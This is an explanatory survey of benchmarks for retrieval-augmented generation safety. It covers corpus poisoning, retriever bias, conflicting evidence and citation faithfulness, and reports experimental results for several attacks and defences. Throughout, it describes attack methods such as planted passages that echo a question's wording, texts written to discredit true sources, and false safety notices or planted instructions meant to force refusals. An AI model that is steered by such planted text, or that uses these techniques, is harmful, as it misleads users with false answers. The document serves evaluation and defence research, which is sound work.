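# Benchmarks for the Safety of Retrieval-Augmented Generation: Poisoned Sources, Biased Retrieval, Conflicting Evidence and Distorted Citations

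## How retrieval-augmented systems answer questions and how they mislead

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search step has fetched. Without retrieval, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can answer from training alone and is limited to what the training data covered. Retrieval lets an operator update the system by changing the documents instead of retraining the model, and it lets answers cite sources that readers can check. AI search engines work this way, as do many customer-service assistants and tools for searching a company's own files.

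Retrieval also makes the answer depend on text that the model's developer never saw. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can steer the output without touching the model or the user's prompt. An outdated page can have the same effect without any attacker. A safety benchmark for RAG measures how often a system misleads its readers, and a good one also identifies the step where the error occurred.

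### From the corpus to a cited answer

The corpus is the collection of documents that the system can search. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, or chunks. OpenAI's developer guide gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours, so a sentence near a cut usually appears whole in at least one chunk. Google's File Search tool also chunks documents, indexes them and then retrieves from them. Chunking can itself cause errors by separating a statement from its context. If the notice that a policy has expired is at the top of a long document and the deadline is several pages down, the chunk with the deadline may not show that it is void.

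An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the same model embeds the question, and the retriever scores the chunks against it. A common score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\sigma(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

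Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. OpenAI illustrates the difference from keyword search with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question and gets a keyword score of 0%, but its cosine similarity is 65%. A sentence about a delicious moon cake has a keyword score of 40% and a cosine similarity of 28%. Embeddings do better here, but cosine similarity measures only closeness to the question. A sentence dating the landing to the wrong year would probably score about as well as the true one.

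Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, write the retrieval step as

$$R(q, D) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $D$ is the corpus of $N$ documents, $D_1$ to $D_N$ (in most products, these are chunks). $E$ is the embedding model, $\sigma$ is the similarity score, and $\mathrm{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ documents with the highest scores. $R(q, D)$ is the set of retrieved documents, or the top $k$ for short. OpenAI's search returns at most 10 results by default and lets developers raise the limit to 50.

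Real products add steps to this basic process. Some rewrite the question before searching, or combine the similarity score with a keyword score. Others use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the first batch of results. A developer can also filter files by attributes such as date, if someone has recorded them.

The generator, the language model that writes the answer, takes over from there:

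$$y = F(q, R(q, D), P)$$

$F$ is the generator, $P$ is the developer's instruction prompt, and $y$ is the answer. The prompt can be very short. One of OpenAI's examples uses "Produce a concise answer to the query based on the provided sources", followed by the retrieved chunks and the question. The sample code labels each chunk with only a file identifier and a file name. A date stored for filtering would reach the generator only if it also appeared in the file name or the text.

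The corpus enters the second formula only through $R(q, D)$, so a document outside the top $k$ cannot help or harm the answer. $F$ stands for a trained model and includes everything the model learned in training. The formula has no separate term for this parametric knowledge, and an answer that came from training can look exactly like one that came from the documents.

*C²-Cite* (2026), which proposes its own citation method, distinguishes models that cite sources as they write an answer from systems that write the answer first and trace its sources afterwards. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a Claude feature, describes the first approach. The software splits plain-text documents into sentences, Claude marks its sources while answering, and a parser converts the marks into the quoted text and its location in the document. Developers can also give each document a title and a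 note on context. Claude receives both but cannot cite them, so a claim may rest partly on text that no citation can point to.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that citations added after the fact are unfaithful by design, because the system searches for a source separately from writing the answer. That criticism fits systems that simply look for a matching passage better than it fits the tracing methods described in *C²-Cite*, which analyse the generator's internal signals for evidence of which source it used. Wallat and colleagues add that citations written together with the answer may be faithful, but are not guaranteed to be.

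### Three pages about returns

An invented example helps distinguish the possible failures. An online shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions from an index of the shop's help pages and a customer forum. A customer asks, "How long do I have to return an item?" The right answer is 30 days. Three pages in the corpus are relevant to the question, and their similarity scores in the table are also invented.

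| Page | Text | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page | "How long do I have to return an item? You have 90 days." | False; an outsider posted it on the forum to mislead | 0.81 |
| Outdated policy | "Customers have 60 days to return an item." | True until the shop changed its terms | 0.74 |
| Current policy | "Goods qualify for a refund if they reach our warehouse within 30 days of delivery." | True | 0.62 |

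Poisoning means deliberately placing a false or misleading document in the corpus. The 90-day page is a poisoned document. The 60-day page is just as wrong today, but it doesn't count as poisoned because nobody put it there to deceive. To work, a poisoned document must score high enough to reach the top $k$ and then move the generator towards the attacker's answer. The planted page reaches the top $k$ by repeating the customer's question word for word. Tran and colleagues distinguish this kind of attack from prompt injection, in which the planted text gives the model instructions instead of false evidence.

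Retrieval bias is a retriever's systematic preference for features other than whether a document answers the question. All three pages address the customer's question, but only one gives the answer that is correct today. The retriever has a retrieval bias if it ranks short pages, or pages that echo the question's wording, above the current policy across many questions rather than just once.

Evidence conflict is disagreement among the retrieved documents, or between them and the generator's parametric knowledge. The first kind occurs when a generator receives both the 60-day page and the 30-day page. The second occurs if the retrieved pages give 60 and 90 days while the generator's training data associated the shop with 30. Conflict often comes from poorly maintained documents rather than an attacker. Deleting the old policy may not end the conflict immediately, since OpenAI warns that search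 results can include a removed file for a short period.

Citation distortion covers two different faults. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call a citation "a promise about provenance", and the promise can fail in either of two ways:

- Citation support is missing when the cited text contains no evidence for the claim. The assistant writes "30 days" and cites the planted page, which gives 90.
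- Citation faithfulness is missing when the cited source did not determine the claim. The assistant writes "30 days" because that figure was common in its training data, then cites the current policy because the number matches. The citation checks out, and yet the policy played no part in the answer. If the shop cuts the period to 14 days next month, the assistant may go on answering 30.

Wallat and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a faithful citation must point to a retrieved document that supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Scoring support and causal effect separately is useful because a combined score would not show which one failed.

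An answer is misleading if it leaves its reader with a false belief, or with more confidence than the evidence warrants. "You have 90 days" is clearly misleading. "You have 30 days" is mildly misleading if the answer omits the warehouse condition, since a customer who posts the parcel on day 29 will miss the deadline. An answer can also mislead when its citation has both support and faithfulness. For example, if the assistant takes the figure of 90 from the planted page and cites that page, the citation meets both criteria, but the customer still has the wrong deadline.

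### What a tester sets and what a tester observes

Poisoning, retrieval bias and evidence conflict are conditions that a tester can set. The tester can add or omit a planted page, swap one retriever for another, or skip the search and give the generator chosen pages in a chosen order. Citation distortion and misleading output are outcomes, so the tester can only run the system and observe whether they occur.

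Retrieval bias does not fit neatly into this scheme. A researcher who studies retrievers alone measures the bias itself, for instance by rewriting a page so that only its length changes and then checking whether its rank changes. Someone who studies the whole system instead takes the biased ranking as a starting condition and measures how it affects the answer. Both approaches are sound as long as the tester is clear about which one they are using.

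The distinction matters because one failure can lead to another. Suppose that $k$ is 2. The planted page and the outdated policy fill both places, so the current policy never reaches the generator. The generator receives two conflicting figures, 90 and 60, and both are wrong, so even careful weighing of the documents cannot produce the correct figure, 30. It answers "90 days". If the software then looks for a source to support that answer, it may cite the shop's official policy, which is on the right topic but gives a different figure. A customer who sees an official page cited under the sentence has little reason to open it. Poisoning, helped by the retriever's bias toward echoed wording, has led to a conflict, then a false answer, then a citation that hides where the answer came from.

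The chain can also break at any stage. With $k$ at 3, the retriever includes the current policy, and a generator that identifies it as current may answer correctly despite the planted page. Tran and colleagues similarly say that the corpus determines what information is available, the retriever determines what the system selects, and the generator determines how the system uses it. A final score alone doesn't show which component failed. If the assistant answers "60 days", the retriever may have left out the current policy, or the generator may have received it and used the old one instead. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the retrieved pages.

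### What a benchmark contains

A benchmark consists of questions, documents, the correct behaviour for each question, and a scoring rule. Tran and colleagues report that many robustness tests take their questions from general question-answering collections such as Natural Questions, HotpotQA and SQuAD. Testers also have to decide how the system receives each question and prompt. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed evaluators, includes this decision in an evaluation protocol, along with how to choose test items and score outputs.

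The correct response depends on which pages the assistant receives. If they include the current policy, it should answer 30 days and cite that policy. If it receives only the outdated page and the planted one, it should probably abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. A benchmark should count abstentions separately from refusals of harmful requests. A scoring rule that accepts only "30 days" would mark abstention as an error and give credit for a lucky guess from training.

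The scoring rule also has to specify which things to compare. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists several pairings. For the retriever, a standard measure is recall at $k$, the share of the relevant documents that reach the top $k$. If the current policy is the only page that counts as relevant, the shop's retriever scores 0 at $k = 2$ and 1 at $k = 3$. For the generator, one can compare the answer with a reference answer to test correctness, or with the retrieved documents to test whether the answer agrees with them. Gan and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but it differs from citation faithfulness. An assistant that repeats the planted page's 90 days is faithful in their sense, even though its answer is wrong.

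For poisoning, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. With $n$ targeted questions, answers $y_i$ and attacker's answers $t_i$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ gives } t_i\,]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the answer matches the attacker's and 0 if it does not. An answer of "60 days" counts 0 here, since the attacker wanted 90, so a low ASR does not mean that the answers are right.

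A high ASR also doesn't prove by itself that the planted documents caused the wrong answers, because the generator might have given some of them anyway. To check, the tester does a clean run, putting the same questions to the same system with an uncorrupted corpus. If 40 of 100 targeted questions produce the attacker's answer with the planted documents in place, and 5 of the same 100 do so in the clean run, the planting accounts for a rise of 35 percentage points, not 40. Khan and Bhuyan argue more generally that whenever a tester edits an input and counts how often the output changes, the tester should also report the unedited baseline, and should not treat it as zero without demonstrating that it is. The clean run must differ only in leaving out the planted documents. In the shop's case, it would drop the planted page but keep the outdated policy, because removing both would attribute the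 shop's own errors to the attacker.

At scale, a judge model usually decides whether "up to three months" matches "90 days", and whether a cited passage supports a sentence. A judge model is a language model or classifier that scores another system's answers. The US standards institute NIST (2026) has presented automated probes of this type, which isolate each claim in an output and check it against the cited source. The International Network advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and warns that automation can skew a test towards what is easy for a machine to score. Whether a citation supports an answer is easier to score than whether the answer is true, and a judge that checks only support would pass "You have 90 days" with a citation to the planted page. To catch that error, the judge needs the reference answer or a record of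 which page the shop endorses.

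## Experiments that put false documents in the corpus

*PoisonedRAG*, by Zou, Geng and colleagues, set the pattern for this research in 2024. In their experiment, an attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, adds a few texts to the corpus, and succeeds if the system then gives that answer. Like the planted page about returns, each text has to reach the top $k$ and then lead the generator to the attacker's answer. With five planted texts per question and $k$ set to 5, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% on several language models, as Korn recounts in *Architecture Matters* (2026).

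Korn objects that five planted texts can fill all five places in this design. The generator then receives no other documents, so the experiment tests whether it follows the documents it is given, as a RAG system is supposed to do, and not whether it can weigh false evidence against true evidence, which is harder.

The two conditions also explain where an ASR comes from. Write $R$ for the event that a planted text reaches the top $k$, and $A$ for the event that the system gives the attacker's answer:

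$$\mathrm{ASR} = P(R)\,P(A \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(A \mid \text{not } R)$$

Korn added one plainly written false passage per question to a corpus of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. An ordinary RAG system retrieved that passage for about 61.5% of the questions, and on those it gave the attacker's answer 52.1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 32.0%, and the measured attack success rate (ASR) was 32.8%. The remaining 0.8 points came from questions where the system gave the attacker's answer without receiving the passage. A system that always retrieved the passage but gave the attacker's answer only a third of the time would have almost the same ASR and need a different repair.

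### Thirteen attacks on the same questions

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose their own questions, models and corpora, which makes their success rates hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran 13 published attacks and 7 defences under common conditions, and called the result RAG Security Bench. Seven of the attacks aim at a chosen wrong answer, three try to make the system refuse a question it could answer, and three try to cause a refusal only when the question contains a trigger phrase. For each kind of attack, the team fixed 100 target questions on which the system does not give the attacker's answer without an attack. The ASR in a clean run is therefore zero, and no baseline has to be subtracted. The default system used the Contriever retriever, a $k$ of 5, and GPT-4o mini as both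 generator and judge model.

On the Natural Questions collection, PoisonedRAG reached an ASR of 62%, well below the originally reported figures. Giving the attacker access to the retriever's parameters raised it only to 64%. Zhang and colleagues think the language model explains most of the difference from the original results. They could only approximate the original set-up because Google has withdrawn PaLM 2, the model it used. Planted instructions, a much cruder method, reached 94%. Two of the three trigger attacks mostly failed, one of them with an ASR of zero, although the team tried to reproduce them faithfully.

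More surprisingly, attacks succeeded less often when the team enlarged the corpus with texts that give the right answer. The team built a medium and a large expansion for each of five question collections. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's ASR fell from 62% to 11% with the medium expansion and to 3% with the large one. The ASR of CorruptRAG-AK, the strongest attack on the expanded corpora, fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. This is partly because the added texts take places in the top $k$ that planted ones would have had. But when the team raised $k$ on the expanded corpora, more planted text was retrieved and most attacks did no better, so the correct passages must also have helped the generator once it received them.

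That is encouraging for well-documented facts, but it is nearly the best case for a defender, because every added text was correct and close to the target question. The shop in the earlier example has only one page with its current return period, so adding general material about returns would not outweigh a planted page.

Most defences did little. Against CorruptRAG-AK on Natural Questions, a filter that looks for statistically odd text left the ASR at 89%, and paraphrasing the question lowered it only to 83%. Paraphrasing even helped some attacks. One that had failed completely succeeded on 30% of questions once the defence was on. TrustRAG, which combines clustering of the retrieved documents with the model's own knowledge, brought CorruptRAG-AK down to 4% and PoisonedRAG to 5%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call its protection limited. Under PoisonedRAG its accuracy was 68%, so 27%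 of questions got neither the right answer nor the attacker's, and the ASR doesn't count these failures.

Many of the planted texts still worked when the team moved them into six more elaborate RAG designs, including some that search in several branches or alternate repeatedly between searching and writing. The clearest exception was FLARE, which searches only when it determines that a search is needed, so it often did not retrieve the planted text. This protection comes from using the corpus less, which is a drawback for anyone who added retrieval to keep answers up to date.

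### The stage at which an attack enters

RAG Security Bench puts its texts in the corpus and lets the retriever do its work. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, also inserted texts further along, directly into the search results or into whatever a filter had let through. They began with 100 questions about Chinese news stories from August and September 2024, each with eight genuine passages that together answer it. Annotators with a background in journalism then wrote or checked the attack texts, which fall into four tasks:

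- "Silver noise" consists of many passages that repeat one part of the answer and crowd out the rest.
- "Inter-context conflict" adds an altered copy of a genuine passage that contradicts the original.
- A "soft ad" works a promotional claim into a genuine passage.
- "White denial of service" uses a false safety notice to make the generator refuse.

Silver noise is unusual in this literature because it misleads by omission and need not contain anything false. An ASR could not measure its effect, since the attacker is not aiming for one specific wrong answer.

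Liang and colleagues tested 14 components: four retrievers, two filters and eight generators. They scored retrieval with a measure they call retrieval accuracy,

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{\mathrm{Recall}(\text{genuine}) + \bigl(1 - \mathrm{Recall}(\text{attack})\bigr)}{2}$$

A retriever that returns every genuine passage and no attack text scores 1. Because the score is an average, 0.5 can mean that the retriever returned everything, including the planted texts, or that it returned nothing. To score the answers, a judge model received a list of true and distorted statements and marked each one according to the answer's content. Its scores matched human judgements in roughly 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the task.

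Attacks did the most damage when they inserted text after filtering and the least when they inserted it into the corpus. This is expected, since about half of the silver noise placed in the corpus never reached the generator. No component was safest against every attack. The retriever with a reranker was the most robust to silver noise but the most susceptible to conflict. A filter that compresses the retrieved passages removed advertisements and false warnings, but it also removed details that the generator needed to answer fully or resolve a contradiction.

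Liang and colleagues found that two small generators, Baichuan 13B and ChatGLM 6B, resisted the false safety notice every time, while GPT-4 resisted it in only 16% of cases. They conclude that lighter models can be safer than stronger ones. A simpler reading is that the notice contains an instruction, which makes it closer to prompt injection than to false evidence, so a model that is bad at following instructions will look robust to it. ChatGLM 6B's other results fit that reading, since it came last of the eight on advertisements and on ASR under conflicting evidence. The share of attack text was also high, at one of the two passages given to the generator in every task except noise.

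### One false passage among honest ones

Korn used a much lower dose of false text, one planted passage with a $k$ of 10, and examined how much the system's design matters. The generator was GPT-5 mini throughout. Korn kept only questions for which the retriever finds a correct passage in the clean corpus and the attacker's answer could not also pass as right, which left 921 questions.

Four system designs were tested on the same questions. The ordinary pipeline searches once and answers. An agentic system can search again and reword its queries. In MADAM-RAG, ten copies of the model each read one passage and debate, then an eleventh writes the answer. A recursive language model receives every passage from the articles found by a broad search, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes code to sort through them.

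The experiments tested each system with two kinds of planted passage. One states the wrong answer in an encyclopedic style. The other, which comes from CorruptRAG-AK, is also written to discredit the sources that give the right answer. The two ASR columns below cover only questions that the system answered correctly with a clean corpus and for which it retrieved the planted passage.

| System | Accuracy, clean corpus | ASR, plain false passage | ASR, CorruptRAG-AK |
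|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pipeline | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Three of the systems are equally accurate on a clean corpus, so an ordinary accuracy test could not have predicted their ranking under attack. A single plain falsehood among ten passages made the ordinary pipeline fail on half of the questions it could otherwise answer.

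CorruptRAG-AK is both easier to retrieve and more persuasive than the plain passage, and Korn tried to separate these effects. On questions where a system retrieved both passages in their respective runs, any difference in ASR must come from the text itself. Over all 921 questions, the gap between the attacks was 50.2 percentage points for the ordinary pipeline, with 32.2 points due to persuasiveness and 18.0 to easier retrieval. For the agentic system, persuasiveness accounted for 30.2 points and easier retrieval for 4.3, so better filtering at the search stage would leave most of its extra weakness in place. Korn also searched the wrong answers for the attack's characteristic wording and found it in 63% of those from the agentic system and 34% of those from the ordinary pipeline. A user reading such an answer would see a false claim together with a reason to distrust the true one.

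The recursive system's low figure is harder to interpret because the planted passage was one among 2,600 rather than one among ten. Korn's design does not separate the protection due to this dilution from the protection due to the way the system reasons. The system was also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for the ordinary pipeline. MADAM-RAG's results provide little evidence about debate in general, because Korn's reimplementation failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with nothing planted. Every system ran on the same language model, so the ranking might change with another.

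### Six false passages that agree

An attacker who can plant one page can often plant several, and agreement among sources is usually a reason to believe them. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) built 2,982 groups of six differently worded passages, with each group supporting a single false answer. ("Sybil" is the security term for one party posing as many.) They distinguish four outcomes: the right answer, the attacker's answer, abstention, and any other answer, which they call drift.

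The usual filter for catching copies, which measures word overlap, caught every group of near-identical passages but none of the groups with varied wording. A filter that compares meaning caught 85.8% of the varied groups at a strict setting and wrongly flagged 1.8% of legitimate passages on a shared topic. A looser setting caught 98.6% but raised the false alarms to 12.1%, because legitimate passages on the same topic also resemble one another.

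To test how wording affects the generator, Lee and Kim removed the retriever and gave Qwen2.5-72B a fixed set of ten passages for each of 500 questions: six planted, two supporting the right answer, and two fillers. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were near-identical and 22.8% when they were varied. It isn't clear why the near-identical passages were so ineffective. If the model had simply discounted the repetition, it should have given the right answer, but it did so only 16.4% of the time and otherwise mostly abstained or gave some other answer. The comparison also covers only one model.

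Lee and Kim focus mainly on the failures that ASR leaves out. Across five models, abstention and drift made up 47% to 66% of all outputs when the planted passages entered through the retriever. But in every pairing of model and retriever, abstention and drift together were more common on the clean corpus than under attack. For Qwen2.5-72B with one retriever, their share was 52.1% on the clean corpus and 47.4% under attack. The attack therefore didn't cause most of these failures, which reflect how these models perform on these questions under strict answer matching. One of the two authors relabelled 250 clean cases of drift by hand and found that 15.2% contained the right answer in a form that the scorer had missed.

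Lee and Kim also compare each question with its own clean run, which gives a better measure of harm. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-72B got right with the clean corpus and the same retriever, it still got 30.4% right when the fixed set of ten passages replaced its search results. It switched to the attacker's answer on 26.2%, abstained on 31.4% and drifted to a different wrong answer on 12.0%. Counting only the attacker's answers would miss more than half of the correct answers lost to the planted passages. How serious those missed cases are depends on how many are drift, which gives the reader a wrong answer, rather than abstentions, which give none.

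In their most quoted comparison, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer almost equally often (21.0% and 21.2%), but GPT-OSS drifted on 41.0% of questions and Qwen on 23.8%. This comparison needs a caveat because between 14% and 23% of GPT-OSS's outputs on these questions ran out of space before finishing, and the scorer counted them as drift.

All of these experiments have one attacker per question. PoisonArena, a 2025 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests attacks that compete with each other.

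### Errors that nobody planted

Stale pages, typing mistakes and bad scans can corrupt a corpus without any attacker. Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested this kind of damage systematically in *RAGStress*. They took 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and used a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to help turn each into a short reference article that states the correct option. The model then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity. With the originals, this made 182,546 documents.

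Factual corruption replaces the correct option with a wrong one. Contradiction leaves the correct option in place and adds a statement that another is right. A numeric typo alters a figure, and "relevance poisoning" only appends a few off-topic sentences. All the documents are in a single index, and a filter at search time controls which versions the retriever can return, so the retriever and the index stay the same across conditions. Five models each answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 runs. The figures for the four kinds of damage are averages over the three severities.

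| Accuracy (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean corpus | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
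| Mixed corpus | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B scores 42.3% without documents, 98.6% with clean ones, and about 27% under factual corruption, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The high clean score is easy to reach because each clean article states the letter of the correct option. A system that only copied that letter would score 100% on the clean corpus and close to 0% under factual corruption, while one that ignored its documents would keep its no-retrieval score in every condition.

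Under factual corruption, therefore, a sensible system can at best roughly match its no-retrieval score, because it would overrule the document where it knew better and be misled where it didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 came within four points of its no-retrieval score, and it still used the clean documents to answer nearly everything it hadn't known. Qwen3-32B knew slightly more than Opus without retrieval (83.1% against 78.6%) but fell to 29.9%, some 45 points below Opus. Llama has the lowest score in the row, but it lost only 15 points from its no-retrieval score, less than Claude Sonnet 4 did, because it knew little to begin with. Whether a system should overrule documents depends on the corpus. The shop's assistant, for example, should not do so if the policy has changed since the model's training.

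Severity affected accuracy less than the type of damage did. Varying the severity of factual corruption changed each model's accuracy by at most three points. Contradictions were the exception, and four of the five models did worst at the middle level. Sonnet 4 scored 55.7% on subtle contradictions, 41.1% on moderate ones and 56.1% on obvious ones. Moderate contradictions may be assertive enough to mislead a model but not obvious enough for it to reject them. But Claude 3 Haiku wrote the text for all three levels from prompts, and no human checked the labels, so the dip could also be a result of how it wrote them.

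Yang and colleagues found mild effects from numeric typos, but they scored the letter of the chosen option, which the typos left intact. Their results should not reassure anyone who runs a help desk. In the shop's policy, the number is the answer, so changing 30 days to 300 would count as factual corruption.

The mixed corpus, in which the retriever could return any version of any article, has a similar problem. About 79% of what it returned was damaged, but every model scored far better than under factual corruption. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixed-corpus accuracy should not stand in for the worst case, and their table supports this. The 79% figure is also misleading, because seven of the 13 versions of each article, including those with typos or padding, still point to the right letter. Three state only the wrong option, and the other three contradict themselves.

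*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses documents collected from the web instead of manufactured errors. Its dataset, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, each with a verdict from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reduced to true or false. The corpus is 16,331 Reddit documents that a web search returned for those claims. Five models from 2023 and 2024 judged each claim with and without retrieval. All five did worse with retrieval, although the prompt included a warning that the documents might be irrelevant or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop, from 74.5% to 68.6% with five retrieved documents, and Llama 3 8B had one of the smallest, from 62.5% to 61.4%.

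This is good evidence that retrieval from a poor corpus can be worse than no retrieval. It is weaker evidence about misleading documents, since 72.5% of the corpus is merely irrelevant to the associated claims. To isolate the effect of misleading documents, Zeng and colleagues gave the models only documents labelled as misleading, and accuracy fell to between 28% and 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random. But the labels came from GPT-4, and a document counted as misleading if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict after reading it. That procedure selects material on which language models err, including claims that GPT-4 might have got wrong without any document. Only 788 of the claims have a misleading document, yet Zeng and colleagues compare the result with accuracy over the whole set. The fair comparison would be with the same models' accuracy on those 788 claims without retrieval.

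### A proof instead of a test

A system that withstands every attack a tester tries may still fail against a new one. Certified robustness aims to address this by proving that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Xiang and colleagues applied the idea to RAG in 2024 with RobustRAG, which generates an answer from each retrieved passage separately and then aggregates the results, so that a poisoned passage cannot influence how the model reads the others.

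A simplified version with voting shows how a guarantee can follow. Suppose the generator answers once for each of the $k$ passages and the system returns the most common answer. On clean passages, the right answer gets $c$ votes and the runner-up gets $r$. An attacker who controls $m$ of the passages can at worst take $m$ votes from the right answer and give them all to the runner-up. The right answer still wins if $c - m > r + m$, which is the same as

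$$c - r > 2m$$

With five passages, a unanimous clean vote protects the answer against any two poisoned passages, whatever they contain. A clean vote of four to one protects it against only one, and no clean vote protects it against three. RobustRAG needs a more complex method because it combines free-text answers instead of counting votes, but its guarantee also depends on a limit to how much of the retrieved evidence is corrupt.

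That limit applies to the top $k$ passages, not to the corpus, so the guarantee may not apply in practice. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Web Conference 2027), Li, Guo and Xu planted three coordinated passages per question and let a retriever choose five. All three reached the top five in 52.9% of cases, so a tiny fraction of the corpus made up most of what the generator received in those cases.

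When at least one planted passage reached the top five, RobustRAG's ASR was 51.2%, compared with 57.6% for a system with no defence. It was 22.8% with one planted passage, 51.9% with two, and 59.1% with three. Li and colleagues say this does not contradict the theorem, because three out of five lies outside its conditions. Even two are hard to withstand, because the inequality above would require all five clean passages to agree. The defence also lowered accuracy on the clean corpus from 32.8% to 21.6%, perhaps because a system that reads passages separately cannot combine them.

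RobustRAG did better in RAG Security Bench, where it cut CorruptRAG-AK's ASR from 88% to 26%, though its accuracy was only 46%. In both experiments, the defence can work only if several clean passages independently give the right answer. The three pages about returns would yield one vote each for 90, 60 and 30 days, so no guarantee would apply.

### From the test corpus to a working system

When researchers plant a false document, they can rerun the question without it to see whether it caused the wrong answer, provided random variation is small. Observing systems in ordinary use seldom allows so firm a conclusion.

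All the targeted attacks described here assume an attacker who knows more than most real ones would. The attacker writes for a particular question, usually knowing its exact wording. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks were less effective in a conversational system that rewrites each question using the earlier dialogue before it searches, because the planted texts matched the original wording. In Korn's tests, attacks tended to succeed in all four systems on questions with short factual answers, about 15 characters long, but failed more often on questions with longer answers in several parts. Most of the collections behind these benchmarks consist of short factual questions, so their success rates probably overstate the danger to long answers, or at least the danger that an entire long answer will be corrupted. The rates would not count a single false sentence inside a long answer.

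Nearly all the false text is also synthetic, and the same few models often generate it, check it and are tested on it. In RAGStress, Claude 3 Haiku produced the errors and two of the five systems tested were Claude models. That could favour them, although Sonnet 4's poor results suggest that belonging to the same model family isn't enough on its own to do well. Lee and Kim used Qwen2.5-72B to approve planted passages and also tested the attack on it. When they inspected 100 of the finished groups by hand, 76 met their strict standard for supporting the false answer. The attack's success rate averaged 3.6 points higher on those 76 than on the full set, so flawed planted text seems to make systems look slightly safer than they are.

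RAGStress uses multiple-choice questions with options A to D, so a model that recognised a contradiction in its documents would still have to pick an option. The format gives no credit for abstaining or for telling the user that the sources disagree, which may be the most useful thing a system can do with a corrupt corpus. Korn's freer format did record such behaviour, but it was difficult to score. Only about 48.5% of the answers that the judge model labelled as correct and openly flagging the contradiction deserved that label.

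An ASR is also conditional on the planted text already being in the corpus. It does not measure how likely that is, which depends on who can write to the corpus or, for a search engine, on what people can place on the live web. The first condition, that the retriever selects the text, varies with which documents the retriever favors. None of the benchmarks here scores citations, so a system that took its answer from a planted page but cited a genuine one would get the same score as a system that cited its real source.

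## Tests of which documents retrievers prefer

A planted page often reaches the top $k$ because it has features that the retriever scores highly. Other pages with those features can push a correct page out of the results even when nobody has planted anything. Ordinary search benchmarks can't isolate these preferences because their documents differ in many ways. Researchers therefore write pairs of documents that differ in only one feature and compare the retriever's scores.

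### Pairs that differ in one feature

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to dense retrievers, which rank documents by their embeddings. Its dataset, ColDeR, reuses Wikipedia texts in which annotators had marked individual facts, such as the publisher of a video game. The team turned each fact into a question ("Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?"). Because they knew which sentence answered it, they could move that sentence, shorten the text around it or remove the answer, and know exactly what had changed.

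For each question, the retriever scores a document $D_1$ that has the feature and a control $D_2$ that lacks it. If $d$ is the first score minus the second, the paired t-test over $n$ questions is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and the denominator is the standard error. Suppose four questions give differences of 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.058. Dividing the latter by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a standard error of about 0.029, so $t$ is about 5.2. Fayyaz and colleagues used 250 questions per test, and at that size a $t$ beyond 1.97 in either direction is statistically significant.

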